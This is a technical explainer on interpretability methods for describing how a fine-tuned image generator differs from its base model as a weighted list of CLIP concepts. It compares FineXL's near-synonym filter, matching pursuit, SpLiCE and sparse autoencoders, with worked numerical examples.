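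Joshi and colleagues tested their method on language models, measuring how well the learned directions correlated with known concept labels, where 1 is a perfect match. On a simple dataset with two correlated concepts, the new method scored 0.90 and the best ordinary sparse autoencoder scored 0.58. The advantage was often smaller on real datasets: 0.62 against 0.61 for refusals to answer, and 0.76 against 0.74 for truthfulness. A probe trained on the labels scored 0.90 for refusals. So if the illustrator already knows which concepts matter to her, labelled examples are likely to give better directions than an unsupervised search.

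*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) addresses almost the same task as FineXL, but inside language models. It starts with the average activation on one set of texts, such as medical answers, and subtracts the average on another, such as general answers. Its method, Steering Vector Dissection, splits the resulting difference-in-means vector into a few directions. Because the two sets have no natural pairs, the method matches each token's activation in one set with the most similar activation in the other and takes the difference. (The illustrator can skip this step, because the same prompt and noise already give her pairs.) The method then trains a sparse autoencoder with only 16 directions on these differences, using about four directions for each.

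To name each direction, the method adds it to the language model's activations and has a second language model describe how the answers change. The method then drops directions that are irrelevant to the first set of texts or whose description doesn't match their effect on new questions. A panel of language models votes on the rest and removes duplicates. For the medical texts, two to four directions remained in each of four settings (two models, at two depths each). In one setting, the directions represented cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings, and diseases.

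Hiramatsu and colleagues measured how similar each direction's effects were from one question to the next. On the medical texts, the surviving directions averaged between 0.33 and 0.46, while the original difference in means scored between 0.14 and 0.21. Some of that advantage came from the filtering. When they replaced the learned directions with 16 randomly chosen differences and applied the same filter, the survivors still scored higher than the difference in means in five of seven settings. The autoencoder mainly helped by producing more usable directions, with 36 surviving across both datasets and all settings, compared with 13 random ones. FineXL also filters its candidates, so random words put through the same steps would be a good control there.

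The 16 directions together reproduced the difference in means with an average cosine of 0.96, which corresponds to a relative residual of 0.28. But the fit used 9 to 14 of the directions, and only 2 to 7 had passed the filter, so much of it may depend on directions with no accepted name. A second training run gave broadly similar concepts but different numbers of them. On the other dataset, enlarging the dictionary from 16 to 128 directions raised the number that passed from 7 to 33. Language models did all the naming and scoring, with no human labels as a check.

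### Directions from the generator itself

*ELROND* (Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2026) finds directions inside a diffusion model, without using CLIP's image space. It generates two images from the same prompt with different noise. It then adds noise to the first image, has the model predict the clean version, and measures how far the prediction is from the second image. The gradient of this distance with respect to the embedding of a word in the prompt gives the small change in that embedding that would move the prediction towards the second image. Repeating this 10,000 times produces many directions, which a sparse autoencoder or principal component analysis (a standard way of finding the main directions of variation) reduces to a smaller set.

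The first test used a small diffusion model trained to draw shapes whose colour, size and position varied in known ways. The recovered directions covered at least 94% of the true ones for each shape. On a large model, a step along a discovered direction changed the picture about three times as much as a random step of the same length, but some discovered directions had no visible effect or produced only chaotic textures.

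ELROND finds what a single model can vary, whereas FineXL finds how two models differ. One could adapt ELROND to compare two models by pairing a base image with a personalized image and computing the gradient in the base model. The derivation suggests that this gradient doesn't capture changes the prompt can't control, so a style that fine-tuning taught from scratch might not appear.

ELROND's directions also belong to the space of prompt embeddings, so they can't be used directly in the sum that approximates the shift vector. The illustrator would have to generate images with and without each direction, encode them with CLIP, and average the differences. Skierś and colleagues warn that the two spaces don't match. They moved from one prompt to another in equal steps and tracked the CLIP embeddings of the resulting images. The distance between the two ends was only 17% of the length of the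 path, and successive steps had an average cosine of −0.47. Independent jitter around a fixed point would give a cosine of about −0.5, so much of the path's crookedness may be noise rather than a smooth bend. Averaging over many images should reduce the noise, but it won't remove any real curvature.

For the illustrator, learned directions work best as a supplement to named concepts. If the named concepts leave a large residual, she can look for learned directions that match it. To name a direction, she can show a vision-language model the images that changed most and least along it.

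### Removing near-synonyms

A pooled list will contain both "vivid" and "vibrant". If both stay, least squares can divide the weight between them almost arbitrarily, and a small change in the sample can shift the weight from one to the other. FineXL sums each candidate's cosines with the concepts already kept and discards the candidate if the sum exceeds a limit. Wang and Gao don't report the limit they used.

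The flaw is that positive and negative cosines cancel. A candidate with a cosine of +0.6 with one kept concept and −0.6 with another scores zero, the same as a word unrelated to either. Yet if the two kept concepts are perpendicular, they already account for 0.36 + 0.36 = 72% of the candidate's squared length.

Opposites can cause the same problem. Suppose the list already has "vivid", and the next candidate is "dull", which has a cosine of −0.8 with "vivid". Its score is negative, so it is accepted. The next candidate, "vibrant", has a cosine of +0.9 with "vivid" and −0.75 with "dull". These add up to a score of 0.15, so "vibrant" is likely to be accepted because "dull" is on the list, even though it nearly duplicates "vivid". A vision-language model could easily propose both "vivid" and "dull" if fine-tuning brightened portraits and muted landscapes.

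A limit on the sum can also reject words that differ from every concept already on the list. A candidate with a cosine of only 0.05 with each of 20 perpendicular concepts scores 1.0, the same as an exact copy of one of them. The same limit therefore becomes stricter as the list grows.

The table compares FineXL's score with two alternatives. The first is the largest absolute cosine between the candidate and any kept concept. The second is the share of the candidate explained by a weighted sum of the kept concepts, fitted by least squares. Skierś and colleagues use the same kind of projection to check ELROND's directions against the true ones.

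| Candidate's cosines with the kept concepts | FineXL's score | Largest absolute cosine | Share already spanned |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.6 and −0.6 (perpendicular concepts) | 0 | 0.6 | 72% |
| +0.9 with "vivid", −0.75 with "dull" | 0.15 | 0.9 | 81% |
| +0.7 and +0.7 (perpendicular concepts) | 1.4 | 0.7 | 98% |
| +0.05 with each of 20 perpendicular concepts | 1.0 | 0.05 | 5% |

The largest absolute cosine is easy to compute and catches synonyms and opposites. It can miss a word that mixes several others, as in the third row, where 98% of the candidate is redundant but no single cosine is above 0.7. The spanned share catches all of these cases. A limit of 70% would reject the first three candidates and keep the fourth. The spanned share rises slowly by chance as the list grows, but 30 kept concepts span only about 6% of a random direction in 512 dimensions.

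Neither alternative fixes FineXL's dependence on order. The filter keeps whichever near-synonym comes first, even if a later one fits better. Suppose the shift points exactly along "vibrant", but "colourful" comes earlier in the list and has a cosine of 0.8 with "vibrant". If the filter rejects "vibrant", the residual is 0.6 instead of zero. Sorting the candidates by how closely they match the shift vector before filtering would put "vibrant" first.

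### Whether distinct concepts must be perpendicular

Wang and Gao justify the filter by citing work on language models that found that concepts with distinct meanings should have perpendicular directions. CLIP's average cosine of 0.03 between concepts seems to support this. It is about what you would expect from random directions in 512 dimensions. But the average can be near zero even if some pairs overlap strongly, especially if positive and negative values cancel.

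Other researchers don't assume that distinct concepts are perpendicular. Joshi and colleagues note that many classical guarantees for recovering concepts require nearly uncorrelated directions, and doubt that the guarantees hold for concepts like truthfulness and harmlessness, which naturally go together. Hiramatsu and colleagues call their directions independent because they affect the model's answers in distinguishable ways, and say they aren't claiming that the directions are perpendicular. Visual styles also overlap. Many watercolours have pastel colours, but "watercolour" and "pastel" are different concepts, and an illustrator would want to know which one a model had learned.

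Least squares doesn't require perpendicular concepts either, only that no concept is a weighted sum of the others. On the flat page, let "pastel" point along (1, 0) and "watercolour" along (0.6, 0.8), with a cosine of 0.6 between them. Suppose fine-tuning only made the pictures more like watercolours, with a shift of (3, 4). With both concepts in the dictionary, the fit correctly gives "watercolour" a weight of 5 and "pastel" a weight of 0. A strict filter that processed "pastel" first would reject "watercolour", giving "pastel" a weight of 3 and leaving a relative residual of 0.8.

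Perpendicular concepts make the list easier to read because each weight stays the same when other concepts are added or removed, and the squared weights add up to the squared length of the approximation. When concepts overlap, each weight can only be interpreted alongside the rest of the list. This drawback is acceptable for keeping "watercolour", since only 36% of it overlaps with "pastel", but not for keeping both "vivid" and "vibrant".

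## Fitting the weights and choosing which concept to add next

The illustrator now has a shift vector and a dictionary, but she still has to decide which concepts go on the list and what weight each one gets. For a given list, least squares gives the best weights with an exact formula. Choosing the list is much harder, and sensible methods can pick different concepts for the same shift.

For example, suppose the shift vector is (0.80, 0.50, 0.30, 0.141). Its length is 1, so the length of any residual is also the relative residual. The first three coordinates measure change along "vivid", "abstract" and "grainy", whose arrows are perpendicular and have length 1. The fourth measures a change that no word in the dictionary describes.

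### Weights for a given list

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their coordinates. When a concept direction has length 1, its inner product with the shift, which we call the match, is the distance the shift extends along that concept. If the concepts on the list are perpendicular, each weight equals the match, so the weights are 0.80 for "vivid", 0.50 for "abstract" and 0.30 for "grainy". Their contributions to the explained share are the squares of these weights, or 64%, 25% and 9%.

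When concepts overlap, part of one concept's match belongs to another, and least squares has to separate them:

**w = (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀv**

The columns of C are the concept directions, CᵀC contains the cosines between them, and Cᵀv contains their matches with the shift. Lu (2026), in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, shows that solving this equation is the same as making the residual perpendicular to every concept on the list. For two concepts with matches m₁ and m₂ and a cosine of ρ between them, the first weight is

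**w₁ = (m₁ − ρm₂) / (1 − ρ²)**

If the dictionary also includes "modern art", with the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0), the new concept has a cosine of 0.8 with "vivid" and 0.6 with "abstract", and its match with the shift is 0.94. The weight of "vivid" is 0.80 on a list with "abstract", but (0.80 − 0.8 × 0.94) / (1 − 0.64), or 0.13, on a list with "modern art". The pictures are the same in both cases, but the 0.13 measures only how much more vivid they became than "modern art" already implies. The illustrator therefore needs to fit all forty models with the same final list to rank them by vividness.

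Overlap also magnifies sampling error in the weights. For two concepts with cosine ρ between them, the factor is 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 1.7 at a cosine of 0.8 and 2.3 at 0.9. But the error before magnification is often small. Sampling error that leaves a relative residual of 0.2, spread evenly over 512 dimensions, changes the match with any one concept by only about 0.009. Real error isn't spread evenly, because pictures vary more in some directions than in others, but the weights can still be fairly accurate even when the residual is mostly noise.

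### FineXL's loop

FineXL takes the pooled candidates one at a time, in whatever order they come. Suppose the order is "vivid", "abstract", "grainy". All three pass the near-synonym filter because they are perpendicular. Fitting "vivid" leaves a residual of √(1 − 0.64) = 0.60. Adding "abstract" and refitting reduces it to 0.33, and adding "grainy" reduces it to 0.14. A threshold of 0.4 therefore needs two concepts, and 0.2 needs three. No number of concepts reaches 0.1, because the fourth coordinate always remains. Wang and Gao record such cases as needing infinitely many concepts.

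In the reverse order, "grainy" leaves a residual error of 0.95, adding "abstract" reduces it to 0.81, and adding "vivid" reduces it to 0.14, so even the 0.4 threshold takes all three concepts to reach. Only two of the six possible orders reach 0.4 with two concepts. The length of FineXL's list therefore depends partly on the order in which a vision-language model happened to list the words.

The loop never removes a concept, so a concept with a weight near zero stays on the list. Wang and Gao leave such concepts out of their charts. If concepts overlap, the weights shown still depend on the omitted concepts, so it is better to delete those concepts and refit.

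A backward pass at the end would correct much of the order dependence. The illustrator tries deleting each concept in turn, refits, and keeps the deletion if the residual stays below the threshold. In the reverse-order example with a threshold of 0.4, this removes "grainy" and leaves "vivid" and "abstract". She should also check the final residual, because the printed algorithm returns a list whether it reached the threshold or ran out of candidates.

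### Why not try every combination

Ideally she would find the smallest set of concepts that gets below the threshold. Fitting every combination would be sure to find it, but the number of combinations grows very quickly with the size of the set. There are 75 million ways to choose five concepts from 100, which would take 75 seconds to fit at a million fits per second. Choosing ten gives 17 trillion combinations and would take about 200 days. Choosing 33, the number FineXL needed at its default threshold, would take about nine trillion years. No known method finds the smallest set quickly for every dictionary.

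Exact search is practical when both the dictionary and the list are short. Choosing five concepts from 30 takes only 142,506 fits, so if the illustrator has reduced her candidates to a few dozen and wants only a handful of concepts, she can try every combination.

### Matching pursuit

For longer lists, the usual compromise is orthogonal matching pursuit, which dates from 1993. Like FineXL, it adds one concept at a time and refits all the weights after each addition. The difference is that it chooses the next concept by how well it matches the current residual:

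1. Start with an empty list, so the residual is the whole shift vector.
2. Compute the match between the residual and every candidate, and add the candidate with the largest match, ignoring its sign.
3. Refit all the weights by least squares and compute the new residual.
4. Repeat until a stopping rule applies, such as a residual threshold or a set number of concepts.

With the three perpendicular concepts, this procedure picks "vivid", then "abstract", then "grainy", regardless of their original order. When all the concepts are perpendicular, it always gives the shortest possible list for a given threshold, because it adds concepts from the largest weight to the smallest. When concepts overlap, the list may not be the shortest possible, but Lu proves that each added concept still reduces the squared residual by at least the square of its match with the residual.

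The original matching pursuit skips the refit. It gives the new concept a weight equal to its match, subtracts the weighted concept from the residual, and leaves the earlier weights unchanged. Each step is faster, but the method can take more steps when concepts overlap. With "modern art" in the dictionary, it needs four concepts to reduce the residual to 0.14, while the orthogonal version needs three. For a dictionary of a few hundred words, the refit takes so little time that there is no reason to skip it.

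A non-negative version considers only positive matches and keeps every weight at or above zero when refitting. Whether this is sensible depends on what a negative weight means, which is discussed below.

The illustrator can also adapt the method to choose one list for all forty models. At each step, she computes each candidate's match with every model's residual and adds up the squares. She adds the candidate with the highest total to the shared list and refits every model. She can first rescale every shift vector to length 1 so that the models that changed most don't dominate the choice.

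### When one broad word hides two changes

Orthogonal matching pursuit does badly in the example once "modern art" is a candidate. "Modern art" has a match of 0.94, higher than that of "vivid", so the method picks it first, which leaves a residual of 0.34. It picks "grainy" second, which reduces the residual to 0.16. The residual is now below the threshold of 0.2 with only two concepts, but the illustrator can't learn from them that the pictures became both more vivid and more abstract. The list is about as vague as "a modern artistic style", the summary that FineXL was meant to improve on.

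| How the concepts are chosen | Residual after 1 | After 2 | After 3 | Needed for 0.4 | Needed for 0.2 | Needed for 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Vivid", "abstract", "grainy" | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 2 | 3 | never reached |
| "Grainy", "abstract", "vivid" | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 3 | 3 | never reached |
| Matching pursuit with "modern art" available | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 1 | 2 | never reached |

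Trying every pair of the four words would give the same answer, because no other pair gets below 0.2. The broad word gives the shortest list, but that list isn't the most informative one here.

Whether FineXL's filter avoids this problem depends on the order of the concepts. If "vivid" and "abstract" come first, "modern art" gets a score of 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, and the filter probably rejects it. If "modern art" comes first, "vivid" scores 0.8 and "abstract" 0.6, so a strict limit would reject both of the more informative words.

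Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, address a similar problem in describing single images. They point out that the shortest explanation of a cat picture is the concept "cat". They therefore arrange concepts in a tree and fill the dictionary with differences between each concept and its parent, such as "polar bear" minus "bear". Their search starts at the top of the tree and considers only the children of the last concept chosen. It also keeps several partial lists of concepts at once (beam search), so that one wrong early choice doesn't spoil the result. On three image-classification datasets, the method recovered the correct concepts more accurately than ordinary orthogonal matching pursuit. Increasing the number of partial lists from 1 to 32 improved precision on ImageNet and increased the running time only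 modestly.

This search works better for animals than for styles. It assumes that the right concepts lie on one path down the tree, but a model's images can become more vivid, more abstract and grainier at once. Beam search alone would not fix the example either, because it ranks partial lists by their residuals and would still put "modern art" and "grainy" first. The illustrator can still borrow the idea of changing the dictionary, and remove "modern art" before the search if it is too vague for her purposes.

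She can find such words by fitting each candidate as a weighted sum of the others, with no negative weights. "Modern art" is exactly 0.8 × "vivid" + 0.6 × "abstract". She can write "vivid" in terms of the other two only as 1.25 × "modern art" − 0.75 × "abstract", which needs a negative weight. A close fit with two or more positive weights therefore suggests a compound word, but doesn't prove it. "Watercolour" might fit partly as "pastel" plus "blurred" and still be the word she wants, so she should make the final decision by meaning.

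### What the coherence guarantee promises

There is a condition under which orthogonal matching pursuit is certain to find the right concepts. It depends on the coherence of the dictionary, written μ, which is the largest cosine between any two concepts, ignoring signs. Suppose the shift is exactly a weighted sum of k concepts, and

**k < (1 + 1/μ) / 2**

Lu shows that no other set of k or fewer concepts can then produce the same shift, and that orthogonal matching pursuit finds the right set in k steps.

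To see why, let W be the largest weight in the true sum. Its concept has a match of at least W × (1 − (k − 1)μ), because each of the other k − 1 true concepts can cancel at most μW of it. A wrong concept has a match of at most kμW, because each of the k true concepts contributes at most μW. A true concept is certain to be chosen if the first bound is larger than the second, and rearranging that inequality gives the formula. The same argument applies at every later step.

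With a coherence of 0.3, the limit is 2.17, so the guarantee covers only two concepts. With two concepts, a true concept has a match of at least 0.7W and a wrong one at most 0.6W. With three, the bounds are 0.4W and 0.9W, so a wrong concept could match better than a true one. Covering five concepts requires every pair to have a cosine below 0.11, and covering 33 requires every pair to be below about 0.015.

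Such low values are impossible in a large dictionary. Lu gives a lower bound on the coherence of any set of directions that outnumbers the dimensions. For 20,000 words in 512 dimensions, the bound is about 0.044, so even with perfectly spaced directions the guarantee would cover at most 11 concepts. It covers far fewer for a real vocabulary, which contains near-synonyms.

In the example, "modern art" and "vivid" have a cosine of 0.8, so the guarantee covers just one concept. The failure is easy to see if the shift is exactly (0.80, 0.50, 0, 0). Three different pairs reproduce it perfectly:

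- "vivid" at 0.80 and "abstract" at 0.50
- "modern art" at 0.83 and "vivid" at 0.13
- "modern art" at 1.00 and "abstract" at −0.10

No method that looks only at the residual and the number of concepts can choose between them.

The guarantee is a worst-case result, and matching pursuit often succeeds where it doesn't apply. For random directions, Lu gives a rough limit of n/(2 ln p) concepts, where n is the number of dimensions and p the number of candidates, or about 25 concepts for 20,000 candidates in 512 dimensions. However, concept directions aren't random. Real shifts also always contain a part that the dictionary doesn't describe, and the exact guarantee doesn't allow for this.

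A tighter version of the condition replaces the single largest cosine with a sum. For each concept, this sum adds the absolute cosines with the k other concepts that overlap it most. If it is below 0.5 for every concept in the dictionary, the guarantee holds for k concepts. Taking absolute values in FineXL's filter would bring its score closer to this sum, for which the guarantee is proven.

For the illustrator, coherence is mainly a warning that her list may not be the only good one. She can test this by removing "modern art", the first concept that matching pursuit chose, and running the algorithm again. It then returns "vivid", "abstract" and "grainy", with a residual of 0.14 instead of 0.16. The two lists are very different but their residuals are nearly equal, so she has to choose between them on other grounds, such as which one describes the pictures better.

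### SpLiCE and the penalty on weights

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, choose concepts without adding them one at a time. SpLiCE's fixed vocabulary has 10,000 common words and 5,000 two-word phrases. For each image, the method finds the weights that minimize

**|v − (w₁c₁ + … + w_N c_N)|² + 2λ(w₁ + … + w_N)**

with every weight at zero or above. Here v is the image embedding after subtracting the average image embedding and rescaling to length 1. The second term charges a price, set by λ, for every unit of weight. A concept stays at zero unless it reduces the squared error by more than its weight costs, so most of the 15,000 weights are exactly zero. Bhalla and colleagues set λ to leave about 5 to 20 concepts per image.

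This approach has two advantages over FineXL's loop. The result doesn't depend on the order of the candidates, and standard software finds the true minimum, which is not possible in general when one limits the number of concepts directly. But the penalty makes the weights too small. For perpendicular concepts, each weight is the match minus λ, or zero if the difference is negative. With λ = 0.25, the weights in the example are 0.55 for "vivid", 0.25 for "abstract" and 0.05 for "grainy". "Grainy" loses five-sixths of its weight, and the relative residual rises from 0.14 to 0.46.

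SpLiCE rescales its final reconstruction to length 1, but that doesn't restore the proportions between the concepts' weights. To compare how much each concept changes, the illustrator should use the penalty only to choose the concepts, then refit their weights by ordinary least squares. A residual threshold also makes sense only after that refit, because the penalty causes part of the residual error.

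The penalty doesn't solve the problem of broad words. It grows with total weight, so it is smaller for "modern art" at 0.94 than for "vivid" at 0.80 plus "abstract" at 0.50, which add up to 1.30. With all four candidates and λ = 0.25, both informative words get a weight of zero.

| Concepts and method | "Vivid" | "Abstract" | "Modern art" | "Grainy" | Relative residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
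| Least squares without "modern art" | 0.80 | 0.50 | – | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Least squares, "modern art" and "grainy" | – | – | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Least squares, adding "vivid" to those two | 0.13 | – | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Least squares, adding "abstract" instead | – | −0.10 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| SpLiCE's penalty without "modern art" | 0.55 | 0.25 | – | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| SpLiCE's penalty with all four | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.39 |

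Bhalla and colleagues also found that a sparse description can keep most of the useful information while fitting the embedding poorly. With 20 to 35 concepts per image, CLIP's accuracy at recognizing scenes fell only from 67% to 66%, yet the reconstructed embeddings were often no closer to the originals than reconstructions from random directions. They attribute this to CLIP also encoding details that have no meaning for people, which the words rightly leave out. This is plausible, but classification mostly tests the objects and scenes in a picture, so the accuracy result is weaker evidence about changes of style.

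### What a negative weight means

SpLiCE doesn't use negative weights because they make little sense for a single picture, such as a negative weight on "tiger" for a photograph of a street. When Bhalla and colleagues allowed them, the reconstruction improved slightly, but the concepts agreed less well with human captions. Li, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)*, impose the same restriction and count a concept as present in an image only if its weight is positive. Their reason is that CLIP compares embeddings by cosine, and an opposite direction may represent either a negation or a dissimilar picture.

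A shift vector, by contrast, describes a change, which can be a decrease. If fine-tuning made the pictures less vivid, the example's shift might be (−0.80, 0.50, 0.30, 0.141). Ordinary least squares gives "vivid" a weight of −0.80 and leaves a residual of 0.14. A non-negative fit sets "vivid" to zero and leaves a residual of 0.81, so the largest change is missing from the list. FineXL's fit allows either sign, which is right for this task.

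Adding antonyms to a non-negative dictionary solves only part of the problem. Two embeddings that point in opposite directions have a cosine of −1, but Bhalla and colleagues measured 71 pairs of opposites in CLIP and found an average cosine of 0.72, or 0.14 after subtracting the average concept embedding. Putting "not" in front of a word changed its embedding even less, with an average cosine of 0.61 after the same subtraction. "Dull" is therefore unlikely to be the exact reverse of "vivid", and a cosine of −0.8 between antonyms, as assumed in the filter example, would be unusual. It makes sense to include both words as candidates and let the fit give either one a positive or negative weight.

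Even for a shift vector, a concept that increased can get a negative weight. In the table above, "abstract" gets −0.10 when fitted together with "modern art", although the pictures became more abstract by 0.50 units. "Modern art" at 1.00 already implies 0.60 units of abstraction, so the fit subtracts the extra 0.10.

She can usually tell the two cases apart by comparing a concept's weight with its match to the whole shift. "Abstract" has a match of +0.50 and a weight of −0.10, so the negative weight is a correction for another concept. In the less-vivid example, "vivid" has a match and a weight of −0.80, which indicates a real decrease. If the signs disagree, she should report the match alongside the weight, or remove the concept that causes the overlap.

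Another option is to fit the two sets of images separately and subtract their average weights. The weights in each fit can then be non-negative, while the differences can have either sign. Bhalla and colleagues used SpLiCE in a similar way to track concepts in car photographs across model years, and the weights for "yellow" and "convertible" broadly followed the true proportions. But the penalty can set a faint concept's weight to zero in both sets and hide a small change between them.

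### Difference vectors and sparse autoencoders

Signs also matter if the illustrator takes her dictionary from a sparse autoencoder. An ordinary one has two parts. The decoder holds the learned directions and adds them up with their weights, as in the sums above. The encoder estimates the weights in a single pass. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, write the encoder as

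**z = Π(Wᵀ(x − b₀) + b)**

Here x is the embedding, b₀ is a fixed vector that the encoder subtracts first, W and b are learned, and Π makes the result sparse. Common choices for Π are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and TopK, which keeps only the k largest numbers.

Judging from the formula, passing the shift vector through this encoder to read off the concepts can fail in three ways if the autoencoder was trained on whole embeddings.

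First, ReLU removes decreases. Suppose a "vivid" feature measures 1.2 in the base images and 0.4 in the personalized ones, and its learned offset in b is −0.1. Encoding the two separately gives 1.1 and 0.3, so the difference is correctly −0.8. Encoding the shift of −0.8 directly gives −0.9 before ReLU and zero after it.

The offset also removes small increases. Suppose "grainy" rises from 0.50 to 0.55, with the same offset of 0.10. Encoding the two embeddings separately gives 0.40 and 0.45, a rise of 0.05. Encoding their difference directly gives 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05, which the encoder sets to zero. An offset that suppresses noise in a whole embedding can be too large for a difference between two embeddings.

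The third problem comes from b₀, which is often close to the average embedding. The average has already cancelled out of the shift vector, so subtracting b₀ adds roughly the negative of the average embedding. This error can be large. Bhalla and colleagues found an average cosine of about 0.3 between pairs of everyday photographs in CLIP. If each embedding has length 1, this implies an average embedding about 0.55 long, which could easily be longer than the shift.

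None of these problems affects the decoder's directions. The illustrator can ignore the encoder, treat those directions as an ordinary dictionary, and fit the shift with orthogonal matching pursuit and signed weights. In the example, that correctly gives "vivid" −0.80. She needs a method that selects a few directions, because Costa and colleagues' autoencoders have 25 times as many directions as dimensions. Encoding each image before subtracting also avoids the three problems, as does training the autoencoder on differences.

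Costa and colleagues built matching pursuit into the autoencoder. Their encoder repeatedly picks the learned direction that best matches the current residual and subtracts its contribution. On four vision models, including CLIP, it explained more of the embeddings than standard autoencoders did with the same number of directions. Taking more steps never increased the error, whereas the TopK version's error could rise when the number of directions differed from the number used in training. The learned directions overlapped more than those of standard autoencoders, but the ones chosen together for an image overlapped less. The tests used whole embeddings, so they don't show how well the method would split a shift vector, but they suggest that a dictionary with many overlapping directions can still work well if each direction is chosen to fit what the earlier ones left unexplained.

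## Finding the error that no list of concepts removes

In the four-coordinate example, the residual stopped at 0.14 because no word in the dictionary pointed along the fourth coordinate. Residuals for real shifts also tend to stop above zero. On Wang and Gao's synthetic images, the relative residual never fell below about 0.093, however low they set the threshold. The residual floor is the residual that remains when every candidate is in the fit. No list drawn from those candidates can get below it, so the illustrator should measure it before she chooses a threshold.

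One least-squares fit using every concept in the pooled list gives the error floor. This fit doesn't need the near-synonym filter, because near-synonyms make only the weights unreliable, and only the residual matters here.

The floor depends on the candidate list as well as the shift, since any 512 independent directions would bring it to zero. Even random directions lower it. On average, p random directions in 512 dimensions explain p/512 of the squared length, so 100 of them leave a relative residual of 0.90, 400 leave 0.47 and 500 leave 0.15. A floor of 0.15 is therefore impressive with 60 words but means very little with 500. As a control, she can fit the same number of words unrelated to the pictures. This is fairer than fitting random directions, because word directions are not spread evenly through the space.

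Better directions also lower the error floor without lengthening the list. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes each pixel of a satellite map as a sum of about 16 directions. Learned directions left 2.7% of the variance unexplained (a relative residual of 0.16), while directions that stayed fixed during training left 22% (a relative residual of 0.47).

The residual error can level off above zero because of sampling noise, text directions that don't match image directions, concepts missing from the list, changes that no word describes, or concepts whose effects don't add when combined. The illustrator needs to know which cause is responsible, because only some can be fixed.

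### Sampling noise

More prompts reduce the noise and leave everything else in place. If the candidate list stays the same, the squared length of the residual after n prompts is about

**|r|² = a² + b²/n**

Here a is the residual length that would remain with unlimited prompts, and b measures the scatter between image pairs. Suppose the true shift has length 1, and the residual is 0.35 long with 50 prompts and 0.25 long with 200. Solving the two equations gives b² = 4 and a = 0.21. Scatter therefore doesn't account for most of the remaining residual, and going from 200 prompts to 2,000 would shorten it only to about 0.21. The list of concepts has to stay fixed as prompts are added, because extra image pairs would otherwise bring in new words from the vision-language model, which would also reduce the residual.

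Splitting the prompts into two random halves, as she did to estimate the sampling error, gives a similar answer from a single set. She fits the two shift vectors (v₁ and v₂) with the whole list, which leaves residuals r₁ and r₂. Then

**noise-corrected floor = √( (r₁ · r₂) / (v₁ · v₂) )**

The dots are inner products. Noise makes each residual longer, but the noise in one half is unrelated to the noise in the other, so on average it adds nothing to their inner product. For example, if the real leftover is 0.2 long and the noise in each half is 0.4 long, each residual is about 0.45 long, but their product averages 0.04, and the square root of that is the correct floor, 0.2. Averaging over several random splits steadies the estimate. If the product of the residuals is near zero or negative, the floor is too low to measure with that many prompts.

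### Text directions that miss the image change

To test for this cause, the illustrator keeps the words but replaces their text directions with directions built from images. If the floor drops sharply, the words were right and the error came from their text directions. The alignment of 0.72 between the two kinds of direction in CLIP suggests that this will often happen.

The pictures used to compute the concept directions need different prompts and noise from those used to compute the shift vector. Otherwise, both calculations would subtract the same base images, whose random quirks would appear on both sides of the fit and make the floor look lower than it is. She should also try image-derived directions for unrelated words. If those lower the floor just as much, the gain comes from using directions along which pictures commonly vary, and has little to do with what the words mean.

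Several studies suggest that image embeddings contain information that text directions can't represent. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) fitted sparse autoencoders to SigLIP 2, a CLIP-type model, on captioned photographs. With 32 active directions, the residual was 0.34 for the images and 0.21 for the captions, and with 128 it was still 0.24 and 0.15. *COMET* (2026) found that a model that embeds sounds and text together has a compact set of directions that both share and a long tail of directions that belong to only one of them. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) reports that subtracting averages brought the average image and text embeddings together but left the two distributions almost as far apart as before.

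*Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) comes closest to the test. It derived directions from the image embeddings and reconstructed those embeddings much more accurately than SpLiCE did with a similar number of words. But SpLiCE's penalty on weights also raises the residual, and directions chosen to fit the embeddings have an advantage over any fixed vocabulary. The illustrator's test isolates the mismatch better because it keeps the words and the fitting method the same.

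### Concepts missing from the list

A larger vocabulary can reveal a missing concept. A steep drop in the residual from adding one or two words suggests that a concept was missing, since chance would produce a slow, even decline as hundreds of words are added. For example, if "cross-hatched" removes 30% of the squared residual and the best of 20,000 random directions removes about 3%, "cross-hatched" probably belongs on the list.

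She should choose the new word using one half of the prompts and measure the drop in error on the other half. A word that fits only the noise in the first half will barely reduce the error on the second.

Adding candidates doesn't always help. In the satellite study, enlarging the dictionary from 512 to 2,048 directions changed the explained share by less than one percentage point when each pixel still used about 16 directions.

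### What larger dictionaries leave behind

Researchers who apply sparse autoencoders to language models have found a similar floor on the error, and they call the error that remains "dark matter". In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) measured how much of this error is predictable. They collected about 247,000 activations, the vectors a language model computes as it reads text, and calculated the autoencoder's error on each. They then trained a linear regression to predict the error from the activation. On activations it hadn't seen, the regression explained 15% to 72% of the variation in the error vector, depending on the autoencoder. A similar regression explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length.

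If a linear map can predict part of the error, the autoencoder is missing directions that a better dictionary might include. The predictable part shrank as the dictionaries grew. The unpredictable part stayed roughly constant in the models' middle layers across a wide range of dictionary sizes. Larger autoencoders failed on mostly the same pieces of text as smaller ones. Choosing the weights with a pursuit algorithm reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but barely affected the unpredictable part, so poor fitting was not its main cause.

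Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each part to check whether the two differ. The one trained on the predictable part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the other, and its features were about five percentage points more interpretable. These modest gaps fit the idea that the unpredictable part contains fewer undiscovered concepts, but they don't show that it contains none.

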